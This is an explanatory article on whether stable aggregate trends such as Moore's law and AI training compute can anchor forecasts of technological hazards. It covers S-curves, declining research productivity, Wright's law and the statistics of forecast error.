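# Forecasting technological hazards from stable aggregate trends while the techniques keep changing

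## What an aggregate trend is, and what a hazard forecast asks of it

Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electrical switches) on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It describes what the industry achieved year after year rather than a law of physics, and the growth continued while the devices inside the chips changed several times. Other totals have grown with similar regularity, including the computation used to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some forecasters use such totals to estimate when a technology will become dangerous, but it is disputed whether a steady trend can support those estimates.

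### What Moore claimed

Moore's original claim, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about cost. Putting more components (transistors, resistors and the like) on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging, so each component gets cheaper. But a bigger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and the spoiled chips raise the cost per component. That cost is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components. In 1965 this number was about 50 per circuit, and it had been rising by "roughly a factor of two per year". Moore saw no reason why that rate should not hold for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

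Moore had only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, he recalled that precision hardly mattered to his argument that integrated circuits would become the cheap way to make electronics.

Ten years later, the number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year, as forecast, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, examined where the growth had come from. Between 1959 and 1975 the number had risen about 65,000-fold. Larger chips explained a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32. He attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the silicon. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer at the same pace, but thought cleverness could add perhaps another factor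 of four. He therefore forecast that the doubling would slow to once every two years by the end of the decade. The 18-month figure that many people attribute to him came from an Intel colleague describing processor performance, as Moore (2003) pointed out in *Keynote Transcript*.

The unit being counted also changed. In 1965 Moore counted components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but his 1975 graph showed the most complex chips available. Mollick (2006) traces further versions of the law, based on the density of memory chips, the number of transistors in a processor and processor speed, and concludes that it is a succession of several laws. He also noticed that the 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968. Moore had left out the chips from those years because none came close to what manufacturers could have built, and including them would have made the line look much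 less regular. What to count is still unsettled. NVIDIA reports 336 billion transistors for its Rubin processor, but they sit on two pieces of silicon joined in one package, so a figure "per chip" depends on whether "chip" means the package or a single piece of silicon.

### Terms and a formula

An aggregate trend is a regular movement over time in a total, or in a best-so-far figure, to which many techniques contribute. A technique is a way of getting the result, such as a chip process or a method of training an AI model. A change of technique occurs when a technique that works differently replaces the dominant one; many writers call a large change a paradigm shift. *The future transistors* (Cao, Bu and colleagues, 2023) describes a series of these changes in electronics. Bipolar transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and metal–oxide–semiconductor (MOS) transistors replaced those in turn. Manufacturers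 then rebuilt the MOS transistor with strained silicon in 2003, new gate materials in 2007 and upright fins in 2011. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has since moved to a design in which the gate completely surrounds the channel, and began volume production in the last quarter of 2025, according to the technology site TechSpot.

Many aggregate trends are exponential: the quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. The usual way to express the pace is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double at its current rate. If x0 is the starting value and d the doubling time, the value after a time t is

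x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d)

Moore's first forecast fits this. It started with 64 components and a doubling time d of one year, which gives 64 · 2^10 = 65,536 components after ten years. If d were two years, the result would be 64 · 2^5 = 2,048, which is smaller by a factor of 32. This is why small errors in a doubling time matter so much over a decade. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, the growth is a straight line with slope 1/d, and forecasters usually extend that line with a ruler or a regression.

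The formula also explains the 1975 revision. When several factors multiply, their doublings add. Over the 16 years Moore examined, a factor of 20 from larger chips is about 4.3 doublings, a factor of 32 from finer lines is 5, and a factor of 100 from cleverness is about 6.6. Together they come to 16, or one a year. Without cleverness, there are 9.3 doublings, or one every 1.7 years, not far from the two years Moore announced.

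### Why forecasters reach for a total

A hazard forecast is a claim about when a technology will become dangerous, how likely that is, or what form the danger will take. The forecaster must tie this claim to a quantity, called its anchor. One way to find an anchor is to understand how a particular device or training method works, what it can do and what its limits are. The other is to extend an aggregate trend.

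To understand a mechanism, researchers have to obtain the technology, test it and work out why it behaves as it does, and engineers may improve or replace it before they finish. The forecast then describes something that nobody uses any more, or a limit that somebody has already found a way round. In chipmaking, Mollick reports that the industry expected photolithography, the printing of circuits with light, to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and that some firms developed expensive alternatives. Manufacturers were still using it when he wrote in 2006. Moore recalled believing that light could print lines no finer than about one micrometre. He later moved the limit to a quarter of a micrometre, but by 2003 factories were mass-producing chips with a 90-nanometre (0.09-micrometre) process. The component count kept rising throughout. To a forecaster who has seen several well-informed predictions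 like these fail, that total looks like a safer basis for a forecast.

The 1975 forecast is a more awkward case because it mixed the two approaches. Moore had seen a new kind of memory chip in the laboratory, built from charge-coupled devices, and he expected it to keep the yearly doubling going for about five more years before the slowdown. It failed as a memory because natural background radiation caused errors in the stored data. The slowdown therefore came almost at once, and the chips of the late 1970s held fewer components than he had predicted. But he was right about the new doubling time of about two years, which he had worked out by examining the separate causes of growth in the total. If he had simply extended the yearly doubling from 65,000 components in 1975, he would have predicted over 60 million by 1985 instead of several million.

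### From a trend to a hazard

Suppose someone forecasts the year by which AI systems will be able to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, and bases that forecast on the growth of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Four steps separate the compute trend from the danger.

1. The trend continues. Training compute has to keep growing at its past rate until the year in question. This fails if money, electricity or chips run short, or if a rush of investment makes the growth faster than before.

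2. The resource becomes capability. Each increase in compute has to improve the systems' grasp of practical biology by a predictable amount. This fails if further compute buys less than it used to, or if a better algorithm gets the same result from a fraction of it.

3. The danger level is known. Somebody has to say how good a system must be before an untrained person could really succeed with its help. This fails if that level is a guess, and a bad guess is costly: if the compute needed is ten times what the forecaster assumed, the date slips by log2(10), or about 3.3, doubling times.

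4. The dangerous property comes with capability, whatever the technique. Systems that know enough to give the help also have to be willing to give it, or easy to talk into it. This fails if a new way of training produces systems that know just as much and reliably refuse.

The forecast date depends on all four steps holding. If a forecaster gives each step an 80 percent chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8^4, or about 41 percent. In practice the steps are unlikely to be independent, since the same change of technique could upset both the second and the fourth. A failed step undermines the date but does not reduce the hazard. The harm could come earlier than the curve suggests, from a smaller model trained in some new way.

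### Two things that may or may not survive

Arguments from trends often confuse two claims about what happens when the technique changes. The first is that the total will keep rising at about its old rate. The second is that a risk-relevant property will persist, meaning a feature of the technology that makes harm more or less likely, such as skill at attacks, a tendency to deceive, or how easily people can inspect how it works. A century of smooth growth in a total could establish the first claim beyond reasonable doubt without supporting the second.

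The last point on Moore's curve, for 1975, was the failed memory chip, a charge-coupled device with 16,384 bits. Its component count fit the trend, but the technique made it vulnerable to radiation, and that weakness could not have been inferred from the component count. Power consumption also depended on the technique. When the industry moved from bipolar circuits to CMOS, the complementary form of MOS, transistor counts kept rising, but the new logic gates drew almost no power except while switching. According to an overview from the engineering association IEEE, their idle consumption was orders of magnitude lower than that of the old gates. A forecaster who extended the trend would have predicted transistor counts correctly, but would have been badly wrong to assume that idle power per gate would stay the same.

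Other properties do change with a trend, at least for a while. In his 2003 talk, Moore showed the power that processors lose to leakage current growing along a steep exponential as transistors shrank. He also described an experimental insulating material that cut the leakage current a hundredfold. So leakage followed the trend while the old material stayed in use, and a change of technique offered a way to break the link. Such properties are harder to track in AI, because nobody can measure a tendency to deceive as directly as an engineer measures a current. A model trained by a new method on more compute may well be more capable, as the trend suggests, but forecasters need separate evidence to tell whether it is also more deceptive or harder to inspect.

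### Who disagrees with whom

People who extrapolate treat a long, regular record as better evidence than any theory of what caused it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil projects accelerating growth in computing power across many kinds of hardware, and the economist Robin Hanson looks for a pattern in the timing and speed of past jumps in economic growth. Both forecast a dramatic change within about a century.

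*Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes a test for "non-causal" models, which project past trends without explaining them. The test uses imagined histories. If one can plausibly change the past data without changing the real outcome, or change the outcome without changing the data, the model is suspect. Hanson's and Kurzweil's models fail, according to the essay. A different climate, for example, could have shifted the date of agriculture without making human brains any easier to copy into a computer. Moore's law passes, even though the essay concedes that its cause is unknown. One reader objected in the comments that stories about single inventions are a weaker guide than a general assumption of exponential progress. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which looked for the medium that physicists thought carried light,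 depended on very finely cut screws that probably could not have been made in 1787, and the general assumption gets that timing roughly right without any information about screws.

Other people accept the trend and expect it to continue, but doubt that it helps much in predicting danger. They want to know how anyone determined the level at which a capability becomes harmful, and why a property that researchers observed under one technique should reappear under the next.

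## How a total can grow smoothly while its techniques are replaced

Whether a trend will outlast the next change of technique depends on what kept it steady through earlier changes. Researchers have offered five explanations: successive S-curves, the averaging of many improvements, effort that shifts to other techniques when one stalls, a shared target, and a growing amount of research. Several can apply to the same industry at once, but each implies a different way for the growth to end, so it matters to a forecaster which ones apply.

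### Successive S-curves

A new technique improves along an S-curve, slowly while engineers sort out its early problems, then quickly, and finally hardly at all as it nears a limit. If a better technique arrives as the old one flattens, growth continues along a new S-curve. The best result available at any time follows the upper edge of these curves, and on a logarithmic scale that edge can look like a straight line.

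Particle accelerators are the classic example. According to *Big and Small* (2010), each type of accelerator since 1930 gained energy exponentially until it reached a ceiling, and physicists then introduced another type. The highest energy reached by any type rose by a factor of 10^10 in 60 years, or about 47% a year. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) also attributes the rise to a succession of new technologies rather than to improvements in existing machines.

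Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, looked for the same pattern in chips. They took the densest Fairchild or Intel product of each year from 1959 to 2013 and counted transistors per square millimetre, so that larger chips would not count as progress. To these figures they fitted a sum of S-curves:

x(t) = Σ K_i / (1 + e^(−r_i (t − τ_i)))

K_i is the ceiling of wave i, r_i is its speed, and τ_i is the year in which it reaches half its ceiling. The upper edge is straight on a logarithmic scale only if each ceiling is the same multiple of the last and the waves are evenly spaced. If that multiple is G and the spacing is T years, the total grows by a factor of G^(1/T) a year. If the gains shrink or successors arrive later, the line bends downward, and if no successor comes, the line levels off.

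The best fit had six waves, with midpoints in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. Burg and Ausubel tentatively match the waves to particular techniques. The dates in the table up to the 1990s come from them, and the later ones from Cao and colleagues and TechSpot.

| Year | Technique | What was new |
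|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Planar transistor (Fairchild) | Flat components in the surface of a silicon wafer |
| 1964 | MOS transistor (General Microelectronics) | An insulated gate whose voltage switches the current |
| 1971 | Silicon gate (Intel 4004) | Gates of silicon instead of metal |
| 1978 | High-density MOS (Intel 8086) | Shorter channels, so smaller transistors |
| 1990s | Deep-ultraviolet laser lithography | Light of shorter wavelength, which prints finer lines |
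| 2003 | Strained silicon | A stretched crystal that carries current faster |
| 2007 | New gate materials | Insulators that leak less current |
| 2011 | Fins | An upright channel with the gate on three sides |
| 2025 | Gate-all-around | A gate that surrounds the channel completely |

The stop-and-go pattern is believable, but the exact number of waves is less certain. On a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the six waves got −46 and a plain exponential with one change of speed got −26. But the six S-curves have 18 adjustable numbers fitted to at most 55 yearly points, and the fitting procedure began by searching for flat stretches. Manufacturers also sell the same product for several years, which produces some flat stretches whatever the engineers are doing.

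The sequence also shows that a change of technique does not always start a new wave. Strained silicon, the new gate materials and fins all arrived after 2000, and density kept rising, but markedly more slowly. Burg and Ausubel drew another S-curve through the midpoints of the six waves. On that projection, which they call speculative, density levels off after one or two more waves. *Forecasting* (2020) similarly remarks that a large S-curve can be decomposed into a cascade of smaller ones. A long run of successful replacements may therefore be the steep part of a larger curve that also levels off.

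### A toy model

If each technique improves the total 100-fold and then stops, and successors arrive every 8 years on average, the total grows in the long run by a factor of 100^(1/8), or about 1.78, each year. This spacing is realistic for chips, since the midpoints of Burg and Ausubel's waves are 8.4 years apart on average, but each of those waves brought a gain of only about 10 to 20 times.

If the gaps vary independently with a standard deviation of 4 years, the average of n gaps has a standard error of 4/√n years. That is 50 percent of the mean for one gap, 35 percent for two, and about 16 percent (1.26 years) for ten. An observer who measured the growth rate over ten replacements would usually get between 1.64-fold and 1.98-fold a year. That range is narrow enough to look like a law, but finding it would take about 80 years of data.

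Growth in a single decade can differ greatly from the long-run average of 316-fold per decade. If each 100-fold gain comes all at once, a decade can only show no growth, 100-fold growth, 10,000-fold growth and so on. If the gaps between replacements follow a gamma distribution (a common choice for waiting times), about a quarter of them last longer than ten years, and a decade picked at random has about an 11 percent chance of containing no replacement.

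So the growth is smooth only over periods that are long compared with the gap between replacements. Someone forecasting five years ahead has little use for the long-run rate and would do better to find out how much further the current technique can improve. Even over 80 years, only the rate settles down. The number of replacements still varies by about 1.6 either way, and because each accounts for a factor of 100, the final level could easily be a thousand times higher or lower than expected.

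Some evidence suggests that real technologies behave like this. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, built a statistical model in which performance stays flat for a random time and then jumps by a random amount. They tested it on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries, by holding back the last five years of each record. The model predicted those years better than smooth exponential or S-shaped curves did. Moore's law failed for at least one technology in every market. Technologies with longer waits between jumps also tended to have larger jumps, so their long-run rates of improvement differed less than the waits alone would suggest.

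### Many independent improvements

The toy model has one technique at a time, but a chip factory depends on lenses, light-sensitive coatings, materials, circuit layouts and much else. If different people improve these separately, a bad year for one will often be a good year for another. Sood and colleagues trace this view of progress to the historian George Basalla and the economist Giovanni Dosi, who saw invention as the accumulation of many small improvements.

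If n independent contributions of equal size each vary by 50 percent around their mean, their sum varies by 50/√n percent, or 5 percent when n is 100. Broad totals should therefore be smoother than narrow ones, and a single technology should improve unevenly. Sood and colleagues found that single technologies improve in steps separated by waits, which fits this, but they did not add the technologies together to see whether the total was smoother.

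The argument's weak point is its assumption that the contributions vary independently. If every pair of contributions has a correlation of 0.2, the variation of the total cannot fall below √0.2, or about 45 percent, of the variation of a single contribution, however many there are. In the example, the total of 100 contributions would vary by 23 percent instead of 5. A recession, a shortage of engineers or a physical limit that affects every part of the process produces such a correlation.

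Averaging also does little to smooth the total when a few large factors dominate. Moore's 1975 breakdown had only three: larger chips, finer lines and cleverness. With so few, the total stays steady mainly if one factor happens to make up for another. Burg and Ausubel describe a case in which gains in density slowed but chips kept getting larger, so the number of transistors per chip kept rising. The transistor count is therefore a poor guide to the state of miniaturisation.

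### Effort moves when a technique stalls

In the toy model, successors appear at random, regardless of how the old technique is doing. In practice, engineers and investors respond to its progress. While the established technique is still cheap to improve, few firms will pay to develop an unproven rival. Once it stalls, the rival becomes the better investment, and people and money move to it. Replacements should therefore cluster around stalls, and the flat stretches should be shorter than they would be if successors appeared at random.

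For the total to keep growing smoothly, rival techniques must already be partly developed. Chipmaking often had such rivals. For example, researchers demonstrated deep-ultraviolet laser lithography in 1982, and manufacturers adopted it commercially in the 1990s. Mollick describes costly alternatives to photolithography that were also developed in advance, but photolithography did not stall when their developers expected it to.

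It is hard to tell from the record whether an old technique stalled before or after firms began moving to its successor. Sood and colleagues mention two reasons why a technology's improvement slows down. It may reach a limit of scale or size, or firms may shift their effort away from it when they start investing in alternatives. In both cases a graph would show one curve levelling off just as the next takes off, so this pattern cannot show that the successor took over because the old technique had reached its limit.

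Spreading effort across techniques can also slow progress in each one. Sood and colleagues found that when more technologies compete in a market, each improves in smaller steps with longer waits between them, as one would expect if they share a limited pool of money and researchers. Growth also stalls if no rival technique is ready to take over, or if the rival starts so far behind that it needs years of investment to catch up. During those years the total stays flat, however much people want it to grow.

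### The trend as a target

A chip factory needs machines, masks and materials from many suppliers, and a new lithography machine is of little use until the rest is ready. The suppliers therefore benefit from working to a common date, which Moore's law provided. The industry used the law to plan research and development cycles, according to *The real cost of sequencing*. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors turned the expected pace into a schedule of what chipmakers and their suppliers would need in the coming years.

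The schedule also worked through competition. Sood and colleagues report Moore's 2003 suggestion that firms invested heavily to reach the predicted performance before their rivals. A firm that expects its competitors to double density in two years has to try to do the same, so the forecast helps bring about what it predicts. If so, growth should be steadier than the underlying science, because firms spend more when they fall behind schedule. It should also be fragile, because once the leading firms stop believing in the pace, each has less reason to pay for it.

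A target cannot be the whole explanation. Moore's data points from 1959 to 1964 predate his law, and the energy of particle accelerators had been climbing since 1930, before the physicist Enrico Fermi presented the trend in 1954. Setting a target also doesn't guarantee that it will be met. Burg and Ausubel conclude that the shrinking of transistors has slowed substantially since 2000 and seems to have departed from the roadmap.

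If people use the trend to set their targets, its past regularity partly reflects their effort to meet those targets, so it gives forecasters less warning of how hard the next doubling will be.

### More research for the same growth

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured what it cost to keep chips on schedule. Their starting point is an identity:

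growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If a constant number of researchers could keep a quantity growing exponentially, research productivity would be constant. To test whether it is, Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have paid for. For growth, they assumed a steady doubling every two years, which is 35 percent a year with continuous compounding, or about 41 percent from one year to the next.

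Between 1971 and 2014 the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed about the same. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year, halving roughly every ten years. The size of the fall depends on whose research spending is counted. The narrowest industry-wide measure gives a factor of 8 and the broadest 26, while Intel's own spending gives 347. The Intel figure mostly reflects Intel rather than the industry, because the company accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971. The version that Bloom and colleagues published in 2020 still gives a headline figure of more than 18.

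The early data could also leave out firms that have since disappeared, which would exaggerate the rise in effort. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they took care to include such firms, among them Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, raises a different objection. Chips had become tens of millions of times denser, so the latest doubling added tens of millions of times as much density as the first, and it is not surprising that it took more people (25 times as many by the comment's figure, instead of 18). Bloom and colleagues concede part of this point when they suggest that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the question that matters for forecasting, because forecasters extrapolate the exponential growth.

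What would happen if the research effort stopped growing? Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity may be falling because so much research has already used up the easier ideas. One simple way to express this is to let productivity fall as density rises:

g = c · s · a^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate, s the research effort, a the density and c a constant. For g to stay at 35 percent while s grows by 6.8 percent a year, β has to be 0.068/0.35, or about 0.19. If s then stays fixed, the growth rate after t years is 0.35/(1 + 0.068t). It falls to about 21 percent after ten years and to half its original value after about fifteen. Growth would slow gradually over a decade or more, even though engineers were still inventing new techniques.

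Research productivity in the United States has fallen even as new fields replaced old ones, with steam giving way to electricity and later to semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues considered whether the invention of new fields might keep productivity constant across the whole economy while it declines within each field. Since the 1930s, however, US research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. New fields may have kept growth going, but they did not reduce the research effort needed to sustain it. This kind of trend is therefore limited by the supply of researchers and money, which a graph of the total does not show.

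### Would a new AI technique take over where the old one stopped?

Today's leading AI systems are built around large language models (LLMs), programs trained to predict text. They use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, believe that LLMs will not lead to human-level AI. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that extrapolating from LLMs may still give the right forecast even if these researchers are right.

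In the past, he writes, new paradigms let AI progress continue after an old one had stopped turning scale into results efficiently. As long as LLMs still benefit from more scale, he argues, the leading companies will not gamble on anything else. If LLMs stop benefiting, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try out proposals they already have, and then progress to resume from the same point at the same rate. A new technique would not need years of scaling up, as the transformer did, because the computing power already exists.

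Alexander also estimates how long a new paradigm would take if nobody had one ready. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted *a* years a probability of *t*/(*a* + *t*) of ending within the next *t* years. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance is one half within nine years and one quarter within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches one quarter in about five years. He expects the real wait to be shorter because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast, which is the offsetting mechanism that Bloom and colleagues measured in chips.

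The same formula gives a one in four chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years. Waiting times with such a long tail have no finite average, so the toy model has no long-run rate to settle to. Lindy's law therefore supports Alexander's claim that a new paradigm could come soon, but not his claim that the handover would be smooth. A smooth handover depends on whether the companies have a workable replacement ready, and he offers no direct evidence that they do.

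The alignment researcher Mark Xu had proposed a mechanism for such handovers some years before, in a discussion that Alexander reproduces in an earlier post, *Biological Anchors*. The discussion was about an essay in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked forecasts of AI based on computing power. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, had argued that growth in hardware accounts for more of AI's progress than growth in human research effort. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, asked how that could be true, and whether simple chatbots like ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, could compete with the language model GPT-3 given enough computing power.

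Xu answered that each algorithm has an "effective compute regime", a range of computing power within which adding more improves results. Above that range, returns fall off steeply. Within an old algorithm's range, a new one performs only somewhat better, perhaps as much as ten times the computing power would achieve, though he stressed that this number was a guess. The new algorithm's main advantage is that its range extends further, so performance can keep rising with compute as it did before. Xu therefore credits most of the improvement to hardware, even though the new algorithm made it possible.

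Computer chess is a fairly good example. In the same discussion, the researcher Paul Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern one. Modern algorithms would have cut the spending on compute needed to win that championship by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware would have cut it by a factor of more than 1,000. Algorithms matter more than hardware for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old algorithms cannot reach it at any realistic scale. Charlie Steiner, another participant, objected that software improvements could still change the hardware needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than hardware improves.

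According to Kosoy, Xu's model makes two assumptions. The first is that researchers find the best algorithm for a given amount of compute soon after that compute becomes available. The second is that performance varies smoothly with compute if researchers always use the best algorithm. She found the second assumption suspicious because she saw no reason for the same relation to hold across very different algorithms.

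Neither Xu's evidence nor Christiano's is enough to answer her. Xu pointed to graphs comparing transformers with an older network design, the LSTM, but both are neural networks that learn from text by similar training. The chess programs all search through possible moves. These comparisons show that the relation can hold when one technique replaces a similar one, but LeCun and Marcus expect a larger change. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes "compute-dependent" from "compute-independent" algorithms, which suggests another way for the relation to change. An algorithm that helped equally at every scale would raise the whole curve, and progress would resume from a higher point than where the old technique stalled.

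The history of chips cannot settle the matter either. A transistor counts as one transistor whether its gate is metal or silicon, so the chip record can show only that a total kept growing. For Alexander's forecast to hold, each increase in compute would also have to add about as much capability under a technique that nobody has yet built as it does now.

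## Turning a trend into a forecast with stated error

Extending a straight line on a logarithmic graph gives one value for each future year, but anyone preparing for a hazard also needs to know how far off that value could be. Researchers estimate this by hindcasting, which means extending the trends of many technologies from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and comparing the results with what happened. The errors they find are a guide to the error of a new forecast made the same way.

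### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly figures on the cost and production of 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They used the data to test six proposed laws that relate unit cost to different factors.

| Law | What the cost depends on |
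|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production, meaning all units made so far |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production one year earlier |
| Goddard | Production in the current year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and current production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

Moore's law, in this general form, states that cost falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law, from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane costs, states that cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things, but Goddard attributed falling costs to economies of scale.

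Nagy and colleagues chose a series of past dates, fitted each law to the data from before each date, and predicted the cost in each later year. They measured error as the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs, so predicting double the true cost and predicting half of it count as errors of the same size.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was only slightly worse at long horizons, and the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. Goddard's law was worse at short horizons. The law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen was worse at long ones, probably because its extra parameter let it fit noise in the data. Nordhaus's law had the same problem more severely. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

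Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The costs of beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to predict.

Errors also grew more than proportionally with the horizon, since the square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 a year. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that solar electricity for homes would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error therefore grows from a factor of 2 after 11 years to a factor of about 5 after 21.

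### Why two different laws forecast equally well

The near-tie between Wright and Moore has a simple explanation, which Sahal first gave in 1979. Wright's law makes cost c a power of cumulative production x:

c = B · x^(−w)

If production grows exponentially at a rate g, then x = x0 · e^(gt), and the cost falls in proportion to e^(−wgt). That is Moore's law with a yearly rate of wg. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology in their data, so Wright's law and Moore's law gave similar forecasts.

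Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached the same conclusion using 51 products and a different statistical model. They showed that the two laws have the same expected error when production grows at a constant rate. Wright's law can do better only if production growth has fluctuated a lot, because fluctuations make it easier to measure how cost responds to production.

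The laws do give different forecasts when production growth speeds up. Solar module costs had been falling by about 10 percent a year while production doubled roughly every three years, so costs fell by about a quarter per doubling. If production began to double every two years, Wright's law would predict a fall of about 14 percent a year, whereas Moore's law would still predict 10. Wright's law is therefore more useful for estimating the effect of a policy or an investment boom, provided that production drives costs down. Lafond and colleagues point out that falling prices could also drive production up, since people buy more when prices are lower.

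Forecasting the cost in a particular year with Wright's law requires a forecast of production. In their hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues used actual production figures, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. For forecasts tied to a date, they regard Moore's law as more convenient and just as good, as long as business continues as usual.

### Cost as a random walk with drift

Nagy and colleagues drew a straight line through all the past data, which gives the latest observation no special role. Solar costs had risen in the years before 2009, so their forecast for the following year dropped sharply back to the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from the latest observation instead. They assume that the logarithm of cost moves by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock:

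y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift (negative if costs are falling), and n_t is the year's shock, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent because each year's change is added to the previous year's value. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift.

To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel out, which leaves

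estimated μ = (y_t − y_(t−m)) / m

so that only the first and last costs in the period affect the estimated slope. The scatter of the yearly changes around their average gives an estimate of K. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the estimated drift, and its error has the variance

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock with variance K², so τ years add a variance of τK². More past data cannot reduce this term.

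The second term comes from error in the estimated slope. The slope is the average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. Over a horizon of τ years, an error in the slope is multiplied by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the history. For a forecast 20 years ahead from five yearly changes, error in the slope accounts for four-fifths of the variance.

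### A worked example

Suppose K is 0.3. In an ordinary year, the cost then ends up about 35 percent above or 26 percent below where the trend would have put it. A value near 0.3 is typical of fast-moving hardware. Farmer and Lafond estimate K at 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for computer memory. For most chemicals, K is 0.1 or less.

With 7 years of history and a horizon of 5 years, the variance is 0.09 · (5 + 25/7), or 0.77. The standard deviation is 0.88, and e^0.88 is about 2.4, so the true value has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying between the forecast divided by 2.4 and the forecast multiplied by 2.4. With 40 years of history, the factor is about 2.0. At a horizon of 10 years, the factor is about 4.4 with 7 years of history and 2.9 with 40. Even if the slope were known perfectly, the factor would be 2.0 at 5 years and 2.6 at 10. A long record therefore narrows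 the ten-year forecast much more than the five-year one.

These figures treat K as known. In practice the forecaster estimates it from the same years of data, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 1.5 for 7 years of history and 1.05 for 40. The errors then follow Student's t distribution, which makes large errors more likely than the normal distribution does.

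A further correction is necessary if shocks come in runs, so that one bad year tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond represent this by letting each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. The variance becomes

K²/(1 + θ²) · [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) · (τ + τ²/m)]

which reduces to the simpler formula when θ is zero. Shocks that come in runs cancel each other less, so the total error is larger. With Farmer and Lafond's preferred value of 0.63, the variance nearly doubles at long horizons. The table gives the factor that corresponds to one standard deviation, with each column adding a correction to the one before. The last column is only approximate for the short history.

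| History | Horizon | K known, independent shocks | K estimated | Correlated shocks too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 5 years | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 40 years | 5 years | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 7 years | 10 years | 4.4 | 6.1 | 11 |
| 40 years | 10 years | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

A hazard forecast usually has to give a date rather than a level. Dividing the logarithmic error by the yearly growth rate gives the approximate error in years. If a quantity doubles every two years, its growth rate is about 0.35 a year, and the simple formula's error for a forecast ten years ahead is about three years with a long history and a little over four with a short one.

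The same distribution gives the chance of an early arrival. Suppose the trend line reaches a dangerous level in ten years. If shocks are independent, the chance that the quantity is already at that level after five years is 5 percent with 7 years of history and 1 percent with 40. Correlated shocks raise these chances to about 9 and 3.5 percent. Someone who must prepare a defence in time may care more about these probabilities than about the central date.

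### How the formula performed

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They used only five yearly changes for each forecast, which let them make 6,391 hindcasts at horizons of up to 20 years. To combine errors from technologies as different as beer and hard disks, they divided each error by that technology's estimated noise.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. They also shrank when the forecasts used longer histories, up to 16 years, the longest that Farmer and Lafond could test properly. But when the formula assumed independent shocks, the predicted squared errors were only about half as large as the actual ones. Setting θ to 0.63 removed this difference, and the distribution of errors then matched the predicted one.

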